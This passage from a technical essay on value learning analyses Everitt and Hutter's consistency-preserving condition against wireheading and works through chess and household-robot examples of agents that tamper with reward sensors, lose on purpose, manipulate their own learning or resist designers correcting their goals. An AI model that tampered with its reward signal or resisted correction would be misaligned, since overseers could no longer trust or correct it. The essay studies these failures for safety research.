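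A year later, Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, gave examples of manipulation that the original principle allows. An agent that thinks two utility functions are equally likely could build a robot that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other. It could also build one that predicts what people will say and rewires them to say the opposite. In both cases the average probability stays at 0.5, but the answers no longer reflect what people wanted.

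The stronger condition excludes these robots if h can include facts about what people would have said. Let h be the fact that people would say "cake" if left alone. Given h, the probability of cake becomes 1 if the robot simply asks them, averages 0.5 under random rewiring, and becomes 0 if the robot reverses the answers. P(u | h) cannot equal all three numbers, so an agent that updates this way violates the condition. But restricting the range of h to make the condition more practical might remove the facts that exclude the robots.

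### Refusing to learn

All these agents manipulate their evidence because they judge outcomes by the values they will have later. Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that instead judges outcomes by its present values, maximising utility averaged over its current beliefs, Σᵤ C(u) u(s). This works if the agent takes only one action, because a false reward cannot change the weights C(u). Over many steps, an agent that kept C(u) fixed would never learn what to value. If it updated C(u) after each reward, it would maximise a different function at each step, which would give it a reason to avoid the updates.

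In the household robot example, if the robot asks its owner, it will serve tea with probability 0.75 and coffee with probability 0.25. By its present values, a cup of tea is worth 0.6 and a cup of coffee 0.4, whatever the owner says. Asking is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, which is less than the 0.6 from serving tea straight away, so the robot serves tea without asking. Tea is already the best choice by those values, so the owner's answer can only leave the robot's choice unchanged or make it worse.

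Armstrong calls the same mistake the naive cake or death problem. It comes from replacing P(u | w) in his formula with P(u | e, a), the probability of u given only the evidence so far and the action. The earlier forum post *Cake or death* says that the initial formulation of value loading, another name for value learning, contained this replacement. Before the programmer answers, the agent gives the cake and death utility functions 50–50 odds, and it uses those odds to value both possible outcomes of asking. One cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1. Not asking is worth 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. With the correct formula, asking is worth 2.

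An agent that can rewrite its own code could go further and remove its ability to learn. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will generally try to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions pursue it too. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show that this depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They compare three kinds of agent:

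- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1.
- An ignorant agent uses its present function but overlooks how a modification would change its later choices. It is indifferent to modifying itself and may do so by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its present function and takes the effect on its later choices into account.

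They prove (Theorem 16) that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by the agent's original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. The proof is by induction. If a successor policy would act suboptimally after some possible observation, adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping a policy that acts optimally, because the agent gives every observation a positive probability. The agent therefore won't adopt it. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

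This is desirable if the original utility function is right. But Everitt and colleagues point out that if the function is supposed to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into a non-learning agent. For the same reason, it will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in the function.

Theorem 16 concerns agents defined to judge the future by their present utility function, such as the robot that would rather not ask. It does not rely on the broader claim that agents in general have reason to preserve their goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues against the usual case for that claim.

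An agent that scores outcomes by its future posterior does not refuse to learn. It uses a single standard throughout, and because that standard already includes the rule for updating on evidence, preserving it also preserves the agent's ability to learn. But the same standard led the chess program to lose on purpose. Everitt and Hutter keep the standard but allow only actions after which B and C assign the same probability to every reward.

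## The consistency condition and the no-wireheading theorem

Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that may take only actions for which its distributions B and C agree about the reward. They prove that this agent values each action by its effect on the world, judged using its prior over utility functions, so it gains nothing by manipulating the evidence.

### Two forecasts of the same reward

The distribution B(r | s) forecasts the observed reward. The agent's beliefs about utility functions give a different forecast:

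C(r | s) = Σᵤ C(u) C(r | s, u)

This is the total prior probability of the functions that assign r to s. For the losing state in the chess example, it is 2/3 for a reward of −1 and 1/3 for a reward of 1. This calculation doesn't involve a sensor, so C forecasts the inner reward. In slides on the paper, Everitt and Hutter label B "physics" and C "ethics".

If the sensor is intact, the observed reward is the inner reward, and the two forecasts ought to agree. Everitt and Hutter assume that they do. Their consistency assumption is that in every non-delusional state, meaning one whose delusion d leaves all rewards unchanged,

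B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r

So if B gives a 60% chance that an intact sensor will report 1 in some position, the utility functions that assign 1 to that position must have a total prior probability of 0.6.

An action is consistency-preserving (CP) if the same equation holds in every state the action might lead to, that is, every s with B(s | a) > 0. The agent takes the CP action with the highest V(a), and Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one CP action exists. The agent has the same value function V(a) as the unconstrained value learner and differs only in which actions it is permitted to take.

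Ideally, a designer would permit exactly the actions that leave the sensor intact. These are all CP, by the consistency assumption, but other actions may be CP too. Everitt and Hutter accept this looser condition because it is much easier to check. To check directly whether the sensor is intact, the designer would have to read its condition from the agent's internal representation of the state, which may be opaque. The designer could instead try to list in advance every sequence of movements that would subvert the sensor, but such a list is very hard to get right.

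Testing whether an action is CP only requires comparing the probabilities B(r | s) and C(r | s) for each state the action might lead to and each possible reward. Suppose a chess program does not know which positions count as wins, and there are three possible rewards. It may then have C(1 | s) = 1/3 in every position. If it considers fixing its sensor at 1, it can predict that it will observe 1, so B(1 | s) = 1. These probabilities differ, so the action is excluded, even though nobody has specified which part of the state describes the sensor or which actions count as tampering.

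### Why a CP action leaves expected beliefs unchanged

To get from the condition on rewards to a result about values, Everitt and Hutter use a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. They call an action expected-ethics-preserving if, for every utility function u and every state s the action might lead to,

C(u) = Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u | s, r)

The right-hand side is the probability the agent expects to give u after seeing the reward. If the chess program loses with its sensor intact, it expects a reward of −1 with probability 2/3, which would rule out u₂, and a reward of 1 with probability 1/3, which would make it certain of u₂. The expected probability of u₂ is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, the same as its prior.

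Lemma 13 states that every CP action is expected-ethics-preserving. For the proof, replace B(r | s) with C(r | s), which the CP condition allows, and write out the posterior using Bayes' rule:

Σᵣ C(r | s) × [C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s)] = C(u) Σᵣ C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The factor C(r | s) cancels, and the remaining probabilities add up to 1 because u assigns exactly one reward to s. Dividing by C(r | s) is safe even if no function in the pool assigns r to s. In that case C(r | s) is 0, so B(r | s) is also 0 and the agent does not expect to see that reward.

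The proof depends on this cancellation. When the two forecasts differ, a factor of B(r | s) / C(r | s) remains. For the chess program that loses with its sensor fixed at 1, this factor is 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3, which raises the probability of u₂ from 1/3 to 1.

Everitt and Hutter relate their condition to the simpler of Armstrong's two principles, which requires the expected probability of each utility function to stay the same for each action. Theirs is stricter because it must hold separately in every state. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the right drink earns 1 and the wrong one 0. The robot plans to choose the drink by coin toss and fix its reward sensor at 1. If it serves tea, it becomes certain that the owner wanted tea, and likewise for coffee. Averaged over the coin toss, its probability for tea is still 0.5, so the plan satisfies the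 simpler principle, but the robot values the plan at 1, whereas an honest plan is worth 0.5. Everitt and Hutter's condition excludes the plan because in the state where the robot has served tea, its expected probability for tea is 1 and not 0.5. In effect, they use Armstrong's stronger principle, which must hold given any fact h, but apply it only to facts that describe the resulting state.

### The theorem

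Theorem 14 states that for the CP agent, the value function reduces to

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵤ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The proof starts from the original definition, with the sum over rewards moved inside:

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵤ B(s | a) [Σᵣ B(r | s) C(u | s, r)] u(s)

The expression in brackets is the expected posterior probability of u. By Lemma 13, it equals C(u) for every CP action, and the agent considers only CP actions. Substituting C(u) gives the theorem.

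The observed reward no longer appears in the formula. An action now has value only through leading to states that score well under the prior average of the utility functions. The agent therefore has the same incentives as a utility agent with the fixed utility function Σᵤ C(u) u(s), and Everitt and Hutter claim only that it avoids wireheading in the same sense as that agent.

As with a utility agent, the theorem doesn't exclude tampering that a utility function itself rewards. Everitt and Hutter therefore add a corollary for pools that contain only inner-state-based utility functions. Any weighted average of such functions is also inner-state-based, so Theorem 22 applies to it. The CP condition already keeps the agent from gaining by manipulating its evidence about utility functions, and restricting the pool also rules out gains from a utility function that values delusion itself.

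By Lemma 27, V(a) equals the expected observed reward for CP actions, so an ordinary reward maximiser that could choose only from these actions would rank them in the same order. In this one-shot setting, the constraint therefore protects the agent by ruling out actions that would make observed reward misleading, not by giving it a goal other than reward. The agent still needs the utility functions to calculate C(r | s) for the test and to learn from the reward once it arrives.

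The constraint also does not make the agent cautious about acting on a poor prior. Everitt and Hutter's slides include a version of cake or death with two equally likely utility functions, one that gives 1 for baking a cake and one that gives 1 for killing a person. The unconstrained agent kills the person and fixes its sensor at 1, because it assigns this action a value of 1. The CP agent cannot do this, since B(1 | s) would be 1 and C(1 | s) only 0.5. But if it leaves the sensor intact, baking and killing are both CP and each has value 0.5, so it chooses between them arbitrarily. If it kills the person, it observes 0 and correctly learns that the utility function for baking was the true one.

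### The chess example, recalculated

In Example 19, Everitt and Hutter apply the test to the same chess program. They state that three sensors are CP in both the neutral and the losing state: an intact sensor, a delusion that always reports 0, and a delusion that swaps 1 and −1 but leaves 0 unchanged. The recalculation below, which is not in their paper, gives a different answer for the losing state.

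The test needs a value of B(r | s) for states with a deluded sensor, which the consistency assumption does not supply. An appendix to the paper shows how to construct one from the prior over utility functions:

B(r | s) = Σᵤ Σᵣ′ C(u) C(r′ | s, u) B(r | s, r′)

Here r′ is the inner reward, and B(r | s, r′) is the probability that the sensor in state s turns r′ into r. For the chess program this probability is always 0 or 1, because each delusion is a deterministic function. To construct B, one weights each utility function by its prior probability, finds the inner reward it assigns to the state, and passes that reward through the sensor. Everitt and Hutter prove that the resulting B satisfies the consistency assumption, provided it correctly describes intact sensors as leaving rewards unchanged.

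The table below gives the results for C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3. It also includes the sensor fixed at 1, and its last column gives the value the original V(a) would assign to each action if the agent were free to take it.

| State | Sensor | B(r \| s) | C(r \| s) | CP? | V(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Intact | 0 with probability 1 | 0 with probability 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Neutral | Always 0 | 0 with probability 1 | 0 with probability 1 | Yes | 0 |
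| Neutral | Sign inverted | 0 with probability 1 | 0 with probability 1 | Yes | 0 |
| Neutral | Always 1 | 1 with probability 1 | 0 with probability 1 | No | Undefined |
| Losing | Intact | −1: 2/3; 1: 1/3 | −1: 2/3; 1: 1/3 | Yes | −1/3 |
| Losing | Always 0 | 0 with probability 1 | −1: 2/3; 1: 1/3 | No | Undefined |
| Losing | Sign inverted | −1: 1/3; 1: 2/3 | −1: 2/3; 1: 1/3 | No | 1/3 |
| Losing | Always 1 | 1 with probability 1 | −1: 2/3; 1: 1/3 | No | 1 |

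Example 19 is correct about both delusions in the neutral state, because both utility functions assign 0 to this state and neither delusion changes a reward of 0.

In the losing state, only the intact sensor satisfies the consistency condition. A sensor that always reports 0 gives B(0 | s) = 1, but no function in the pool assigns 0 to a loss, so C(0 | s) = 0 and the posterior is undefined. Inverting the sign gives B(1 | s) = 2/3, while C(1 | s) = 1/3. Everitt and Hutter justify admitting these delusions by arguing that they preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for u₁ and u₂, but inversion reverses it here. A reward of 1, which is evidence for u₂, should be half as likely as a reward of −1, and the inverted sensor makes it twice as likely.

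Example 19 gives every loss with one of these sensors a value of −1/3, but that figure comes from Theorem 14, which applies only to CP actions. Under the original definition, a loss with an inverted sensor is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = +1/3. This is more than the 0 available in the neutral state, so a program allowed to invert its sensor would again lose on purpose.

The mistake affects only the example, because Lemma 13 and Theorem 14 concern CP actions and inversion in the losing state is not a CP action. The example's conclusion still holds. CP actions are worth 0 in the neutral state and −1/3 in the losing state, so the program avoids losing.

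The recalculation assumes that the program has an accurate model of its inverted sensor. If B treated that sensor as intact, the action would pass the test. The result also depends on the unequal prior. If u₁ and u₂ were equally likely, inversion would leave both rewards with probability 1/2 and would be CP even in the losing state.

The same check works for every sensor the program could build. With three possible rewards there are 3³ = 27 functions from rewards to rewards, and the program can pair each with either state, so it has 54 actions. An action that leads to the neutral state is CP if its sensor leaves 0 unchanged, which 9 functions do. An action that leads to the losing state is CP if its sensor leaves both −1 and 1 unchanged, which 3 functions do, differing only in what they do to a reward of 0. So 12 of the 54 actions are CP, and none of them alters a reward to which the program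 assigns nonzero probability in the state it reaches.

Nine of these actions tie for the best value, and eight of them change the sensor. In a note in the published version of the paper, Everitt and Hutter concede that an agent could technically delude itself through a CP action, but they point out that it has no incentive to. They also expect the agent to prefer an intact sensor because of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that altering a signal can never make it more informative. That preference cannot come from Theorem 14, because the agent there acts only once and has no later decision in which to use the information.

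### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter also tested the agent in a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor could be intact, invert the sign of the reward, always report −3 or always report 3. The possible rewards were the whole numbers from −3 to 3, and the agent could go directly to any state.

The pool contained ten utility functions of the form

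u(s) = c₀ + c₁ s + c₂ sin(s + c₂)

with s running from −10 to 9. Different coefficients gave constant functions, straight lines and waves. The functions covered all 20 states and not just the five inner ones, so they were not inner-state-based. The simulation therefore tested the CP condition without the extra protection of the corollary.

To construct B, Everitt and Hutter sorted the functions from simplest to most complicated and gave each a prior probability proportional to 1 divided by its place in the list. The simplest function received about 34% and the most complicated about 3.4%. They then passed the resulting rewards through each sensor, as in the chess calculation.

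They did not simply hand this prior to the CP agent. The agent had to recover C(u) from B(r | s), using two states that it knew to be non-delusional. In such a state, the consistency assumption gives one equation for each reward:

B(r | s) = Σᵤ C(u) C(r | s, u)

The left-hand side is known, and the unknowns are the prior probabilities C(u). In the chess example, a single non-delusional losing state would be enough, because the forecast probability of −1 there must equal C(u₁). The neutral state would be useless, since u₁ and u₂ assign it the same utility. In the simulation, one state gives seven equations for ten unknowns, so the agent needs at least two states. Everitt and Hutter found that two well-chosen states were enough to recover the prior to high precision by least squares.

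The reward maximiser always went to a state whose sensor was fixed at 3, the highest possible reward. The CP agent chose only from its CP actions, which under most parameter settings led only to states with an intact sensor. Inversion usually failed the CP test too, which Everitt and Hutter attribute to asymmetries in the prior. In the recalculated chess example, priors of 2/3 and 1/3 likewise exclude an inversion that equal priors would allow.

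The slides report that in a similar multi-step simulation, the CP agent usually learned the true utility function. It sometimes failed because it stopped exploring, a known weakness of Bayesian agents.

These results confirm that an agent can recover C and carry out the test, and that the test catches crude tampering. They are weaker evidence about agents that learn B from experience. Everitt and Hutter built B from a prior over the same ten functions and gave it a correct description of every sensor, so the consistency assumption was true by design.

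### A version for many steps

Theorem 14 covers an agent that acts once. Two years later, Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, gave a version of the test for agents that act repeatedly. (They replaced this technical report with another paper in 2019.)

The agent uses a distribution ξ to forecast future events, including the data it will receive about its goal. A separate component, the reward predictor, has a distribution ξ̂ over possible reward functions R. ξ and ξ̂ correspond to B and C. The predictor may treat all its data as accurate, even if the agent could foresee that some of it will be corrupt.

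Everitt and Hutter permit a policy π only if, for every candidate reward function R,

ξ̂(R | h) = Σ_f ξ(f | h, π) ξ̂(R | h, f)

where h is the history so far and f runs over possible continuations. The left-hand side is the predictor's current belief, and the right-hand side is the belief the agent expects the predictor to have if it follows π. A policy of feeding the predictor false data in favour of a reward function that always gives the maximum would raise the right-hand side for that function, so the test would exclude it.

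To show that the test works, Everitt and Hutter compare two policies that produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities and differ only in the data that reach the predictor. They prove in Theorem 28 that the agent is indifferent between two such policies if they satisfy a stricter form of the test, in which the equality must hold given each possible sequence of actions and observations. As before, the proof groups the terms for each reward function and replaces the expected future belief with the current one, which removes the data from the expression. The comparison is artificial because a policy that produces honest data would normally use those data to choose better actions. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge this about the same set-up in a neighbouring theorem.

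An agent that uses a single distribution for everything does not need the test. If ξ̂ = ξ, the expected future belief equals the current belief under every policy. The same law of probability prevents an honest Bayesian from planning to persuade itself. Everitt and Hutter consider separate components mainly because engineers find it convenient to build systems in parts and full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation.

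However, when the components are separate, a policy can fail the test without manipulating anything. Suppose the household robot already knows that its owner is about to say "coffee" regardless of what it does, but its reward predictor still gives tea a probability of 0.6. Every policy will then predictably move the predictor towards coffee, so none passes the test. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected future belief with the belief the agent would expect under some default policy, instead of with the current belief. The robot could then listen to its owner, because it would hear "coffee" under the default policy too.

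## What the consistency theorem assumes and where it fails

The proof of Theorem 14 uses only the definition of a CP action. The theorem would therefore still hold for an agent with no CP actions, or one whose only CP actions were delusional, but it would be little help to a designer. Everitt and Hutter need further assumptions to ensure that honest actions are CP, that the agent learns the right thing from its reward, and that no utility function in the pool assigns high utility to the delusion itself. They also assume that the agent acts only once.

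### When honest actions fail the test

The consistency assumption requires B and C to agree wherever the sensor is intact. In practice they could easily come to disagree. B is a forecast of what will happen, so anything the agent learns about the world can improve it, whereas C changes only when the agent receives a reward.

Suppose the household robot earns 1 for the right drink and 0 for the wrong one, and C gives tea a probability of 0.6. The robot then overhears its owner ordering coffee in a café. The probability of tea implied by B falls to 0.4, but C still gives 0.6. The robot can leave its sensor intact or swap its readings of 0 and 1.

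| Action | B(1 \| s) | C(1 \| s) | CP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve tea, sensor intact | 0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| Serve coffee, sensor intact | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| Serve tea, readings swapped | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Serve coffee, readings swapped | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |

The test excludes both honest actions and permits both delusional ones. The robot serves tea with the readings swapped, which it values at 0.6, although its own better information favours coffee. It then learns the opposite of the truth. If the owner wanted coffee, the robot observes 1 and becomes certain that the owner wanted tea. If the owner wanted tea, it observes 0 and becomes certain that the owner wanted coffee.

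This example works only because B and C disagree by exactly the right amount. With most other numbers, no action is CP. If the robot were 95% sure that its owner wanted coffee, then B(1 | s) after serving tea would be 0.05 with an intact sensor, 0.95 with the readings swapped, and 0 or 1 with a jammed sensor. None of these equals 0.6, and serving coffee fails in the same way. Everitt and Hutter's assumption that at least one CP action exists would then be false, although they think doing nothing is a plausible candidate.

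Even doing nothing can fail, because B and C must agree in *every* state that the action might lead to, however unlikely. Suppose that, whatever the robot does, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the sensor will jam at 1. If the robot serves no drink, every utility function in its pool assigns 0, but B predicts a reward of 1 in the jammed state. This rules out every action, including doing nothing.

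### Delusion by accident

Everitt and Hutter rule out such faults by assuming that delusion happens only by deliberate choice. They call this assumption very natural, since people who train reinforcement-learning agents already assume that the agent receives the reward they send. Their argument that the agent learns the true utility function also depends on this assumption.

Suppose someone has crossed the wires of the chess program's sensor so that it swaps 1 and −1, but the program's B still treats the sensor as intact. Every move then passes the test. The first time the program loses a game, it observes 1 and concludes with certainty that losing is the goal. From then on it loses on purpose, and each defeat produces the 1 it now expects. Theorem 14 holds throughout, so the program never has an incentive to delude itself.

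### A utility function that approves of the delusion

The corollary to Theorem 14 applies only if every utility function in the pool is inner-state-based. Everitt and Hutter note that a function such as d(u′(x)), which passes its score through the sensor, always fits the observed reward, whether or not the sensor is intact, so learning does not rule it out. They suggest that its prior probability might be low enough for the incentive it creates not to matter.

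Consider a robot with three functions in its pool. One assigns value to serving tea and another to serving coffee, each with probability 0.45. The third, with probability 0.1, assigns value to serving water but passes its score through the sensor. At first the test prevents the robot from fixing its sensor at 1. If the robot did so and served tea, B(1 | s) would be 1, but C(1 | s) would be only 0.55 because the coffee function assigns 0 to that state.

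Now suppose the robot serves tea honestly and observes 0. This rules out the tea function and raises the probability of the coffee function to about 0.82 and of the third function to about 0.18. If the robot next serves coffee with its sensor fixed at 1, both remaining functions assign 1 to the result. C(1 | s) is therefore 1, the same as B(1 | s), so the action is CP. The robot values this action at 1 and serving coffee honestly at 0.82, so it fixes the sensor.

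The robot would have tampered even if the third function had a low prior. The incentive to tamper equals the current probability of that function, and since tampering has no downside for the robot, any positive probability is enough. Tampering also destroys evidence the robot needs. If its owner actually wanted water, serving coffee without tampering would have earned 0 and ruled out the coffee function.

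### Where consistent beliefs could come from

So far the examples have taken B and C as given. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter sketch two ways to make them consistent.

The designer can start from B and extract C from states with an honest sensor, as Everitt and Hutter did in their simulation. One way to find such states is to run the agent in a situation where it could not have deluded itself. Let b be the list of probabilities B(r | s) in one such state, with one entry for each reward, and let c be the list of unknown prior probabilities C(u). Let M be a matrix with a row for each reward and a column for each utility function, containing a 1 where that function assigns that reward to the state and a 0 elsewhere. The consistency assumption then becomes

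b = Mc

For the chess program in an honest losing state, b is (2/3, 0, 1/3) for the rewards −1, 0 and 1, and solving the equation gives back the prior of 2/3 and 1/3. If one state is not enough, the designer adds the rows for further honest states and solves by least squares:

c = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀb

Everitt and Hutter give |U|/|R| as a lower bound on the number of honest states needed, where |U| is the number of utility functions and |R| the number of possible rewards. Two states, the minimum by this bound, were enough in the simulation, but in other cases the bound is too low. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so every state after the first contributes at most |R| − 1 new equations. A robot with twelve utility functions and two possible rewards, 0 and 1, would need at least eleven honest states, while the bound gives six.

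Some priors cannot be recovered from any number of honest states. When the sensor is intact, d(u′(x)) equals u′(x), so a function that passes its score through the sensor has the same column in M as its honest counterpart. MᵀM therefore has no inverse, and the equations determine only the pair's total probability. The designer has to remove such functions from the pool by some other means.

A mistake about which states are honest can be just as damaging. If the designer extracted C from a losing state in which the chess program's sensor was inverted, b would be (1/3, 0, 2/3), and the program would conclude that C(u₂) = 2/3. Losing with an intact sensor would then fail the test, but losing with an inverted one would pass and have a value of +1/3, so the program would lose on purpose.

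B may also match no prior. Suppose B gives −1 a probability of 2/3 in one honest losing state and 1/2 in another. The pool contains only u₁ and u₂, which do not distinguish between these states, so no single value of C(u₁) fits both. Least squares gives 7/12, and neither state then passes an exact test.

The recalculated chess example used the other construction, which starts from C and works towards B. This construction needs a model of the sensor, B(r | s, r′), which Everitt and Hutter fear would be too hard to specify in most settings, for the same reason that it is hard to check a sensor directly.

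They also point out that an agent with such a model could maximise the expected inner reward directly:

V(a) = Σᵣ′ P(r′ | a) r′

The agent can calculate P(r′ | a) from B(s | a) and the prior over utility functions. The model of the sensor is what allows it to learn correctly afterwards, because it can work backwards from the reading:

P(u | s, r) ∝ C(u) Σᵣ′ C(r′ | s, u) B(r | s, r′)

If the chess program loses with an inverted sensor and observes 1, it infers that the inner reward was −1 and correctly becomes certain of u₁. If its sensor always reports 1, the reading is equally likely under both functions, so the probability of u₁ stays at 2/3. No sensor setting can raise the value of losing above −1/3, and the program doesn't need a list of permitted actions. A designer therefore needs the CP test only when this construction is unavailable, and must then rely on states that are believed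 to be honest.

Everitt and Hutter also mention a third possibility, using a Solomonoff prior for both distributions. Such a prior covers all computable hypotheses and favours simpler ones. They hope two such priors might be consistent enough for the gist of Theorem 14 to hold.

### How much disagreement is tolerable

That hope depends on how sensitive the results are to small differences between B and C, a question that Everitt and Hutter's paper leaves open. The following derivation, which is not in the paper, gives an answer for an agent that acts once and learns from rewards.

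Let H(a) be the honest value of an action, meaning the value that Theorem 14 gives to CP actions. In each state, the prior average of the utility functions equals the average reward under C, so

H(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) Σᵣ C(r | s) r

By Lemma 27, V(a) has the same form with B(r | s) in place of C(r | s), provided that the posterior is defined for every reward the agent might observe. Subtracting one from the other gives

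V(a) − H(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) Σᵣ [B(r | s) − C(r | s)] r

Let D(s) be the total variation distance between the two forecasts in state s, which is half the sum of the absolute differences |B(r | s) − C(r | s)|. This is the amount of probability one would have to move between rewards to turn one forecast into the other. Moving an amount m can change the average reward by at most m times the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Therefore

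|V(a) − H(a)| ≤ (r_max − r_min) × Σₛ B(s | a) D(s)

In the losing state of the inverted chess sensor example, B assigns probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 to the rewards −1 and 1, while C assigns 2/3 and 1/3. The distance between B and C is 1/3 and the rewards span a range of 2, so the error can be at most 2/3. The actual values, V(a) = 1/3 and H(a) = −1/3, differ by exactly 2/3, so no smaller bound would hold in general.

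Suppose a designer relaxes the test and allows any action that can lead only to states where D(s) is at most δ. If the consistency assumption holds, honest actions have no error, so the agent gives up at most (r_max − r_min) × δ of honest value by choosing a delusional action. In the chess example, the apparent value of losing cannot exceed −1/3 + 2δ, so the program has no reason to lose on purpose unless δ is greater than 1/6.

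The bound also covers the sensor that has one chance in a million of jamming. The distance in the jammed state is at most 1, so with rewards between 0 and 1 the fault can distort the value of an action by at most a millionth. It would be reasonable to allow an error this small. Everitt and Hutter ask whether one could relax the CP condition more generally, so that B and C need only agree on average over the states an action might lead to. The formula for V(a) − H(a) shows that the value would still be exactly right, because it depends only on the average forecast of each reward.

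However, the relaxed condition would still let the agent distort what it learns. Suppose the robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. It tosses a coin to choose the drink and sets its sensor to report 1 after tea and 0 after coffee. Averaged over the coin toss, B and C both assign probability 0.5 to a reward of 1, so the plan's value is 0.5, the same as without tampering. But whichever drink it serves, the robot ends up certain that its owner wants tea. Although this gains it nothing if it acts only once, a robot with more drinks to serve could then expect full reward for each cup of tea.

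The bound also does not apply when the agent expects a reward that no function in the pool allows, as with a sensor that always reports 0 in the losing state. And because the bound measures error against the agent's own prior, B and C can agree perfectly and both be wrong about the owner.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, prove an approximate guarantee that does refer to the intended reward. Their method treats each new piece of experience as a possible change to the agent's values. It forecasts the policies the agent would learn with and without that experience, then scores both using the agent's current estimate of long-run reward. The agent keeps the experience only if doing so does not lower the score. If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, any experience the agent keeps can make the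 forecast policy worse by at most 2ε, since one score may be ε too high and the other ε too low.

The guarantee depends on ε being small, and Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ensures this in general. Their method also needs starting experience free of reward hacking, because otherwise the estimate could not distinguish real progress from a hack. Everitt and Hutter similarly need states with an honest sensor. For the grid-based tasks, Opryshko and colleagues collected the starting experience in versions of the environment with the opportunity to hack removed.

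### More than one action

A change to a sensor can be harmless when the agent makes it but harmful later. In the neutral chess position, for example, the test allows the program to fix its sensor at 0. If the change is permanent, no later position in which some utility function expects a reward of 1 or −1 can pass the test, because the sensor will never report either value. The test still prevents the program from learning anything false, but it also restricts the program to positions where it can't learn anything.

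The multi-step version of the test, in which the agent compares the reward predictor's current and expected future beliefs, applies to whole policies rather than single actions. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter claim only that this test removes the direct incentive to corrupt data. An agent has a direct incentive if it prefers a policy because the false data will make the reward predictor give high rewards. It has an indirect incentive if it prefers a data-corrupting policy for any other reason, such as the actions and observations the policy produces. They consider an indirect incentive dangerous mainly when it reinforces itself, because the corrupt data then lead the predictor to keep favouring the policies that corrupt the data. The chess program with crossed wires is in such a loop, although it did not cause the original fault.

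The multi-step version also needs protection at two points that the test does not cover. One is the predictor's output. The agent has to use the predictor to score simulated futures, not to maximise the number it outputs. Otherwise the agent has an incentive to take control of that number, and Everitt and Hutter note that protecting the training data would then be useless.

The agent can also manipulate its own observations. In the one-shot theorem, utility depends on the state, but the predictor scores actions and observations, so an agent could leave the training data alone and still feed itself images of a job well done. Everitt and Hutter rely partly on the person who supplies the data to prevent this. If that person keeps reporting that things are going badly, the predictor will learn to give the false images a low score, and the agent must either do something useful or find a new trick.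 How well this works depends on how fast the predictor learns and how easily the agent can find new tricks.

The test requires each component to use Bayesian reasoning and complicates the design, so Everitt and Hutter are also unsure whether such a system would be easier to build than a single integrated Bayesian agent, which would not need the test.

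## Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning over many steps

The consistency condition forbids some of the agent's actions, whereas Armstrong and colleagues place conditions on the learning rule. Their agent learns its reward function and pursues it over the same series of turns. If the rule is unriggable, the agent cannot, on average, shift what it learns in a direction it chooses. If the rule is uninfluenceable, the agent is learning about a fact that its actions cannot change. Every uninfluenceable rule is also unriggable. The converse holds only in a weak sense, and an agent can exploit a rule that is unriggable but influenceable.

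### Rules that turn histories into goals

A reward function R here assigns a number to each complete history, which is the total reward for everything that happened. A reward-learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that R is the correct reward function once the complete history is h. If ξ is the agent's prior over environments, the value of following a policy π is

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

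This is Dewey's value-learning formula in slightly different notation.

A reward-learning process has to meet very few requirements. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, describes a coin lying on a rock. A woman may examine the coin in an hour, and she has to predict which side will be up an hour after that. A sensible rule is to give each side a probability of ½ until she looks, and then to believe whatever she last saw. If she can also turn the coin over while examining it, the same rule lets her choose the answer.

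In another example from the post, an AI wants to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If it immediately asks one at random and believes the answer, it has a proper learning process, although it may learn the wrong preference. Working out which guard is truthful and then believing only him seems better, but it lets the AI manipulate what it learns. Suppose the AI is almost sure which guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and would find death easier to maximise. It can then stop investigating just before it becomes certain, or force the guard to change his answer.

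Armstrong and colleagues define an uninfluenceable process by means of a second rule, η, which assigns probabilities to reward functions given the *environment*. The agent never observes the environment μ directly, so it has to average over the environments that its history leaves open:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

The process ρ is uninfluenceable for the prior ξ if some η makes this equation true for every reward function and every complete history. The agent's actions can then affect how much it learns about μ, but the correct reward function depends only on μ.

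For the weaker property, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R

This average is itself a reward function. The process is unriggable for ξ if, from every partial history g, the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy π:

Σₕ P(h | g, π, ξ) e(h) does not depend on π

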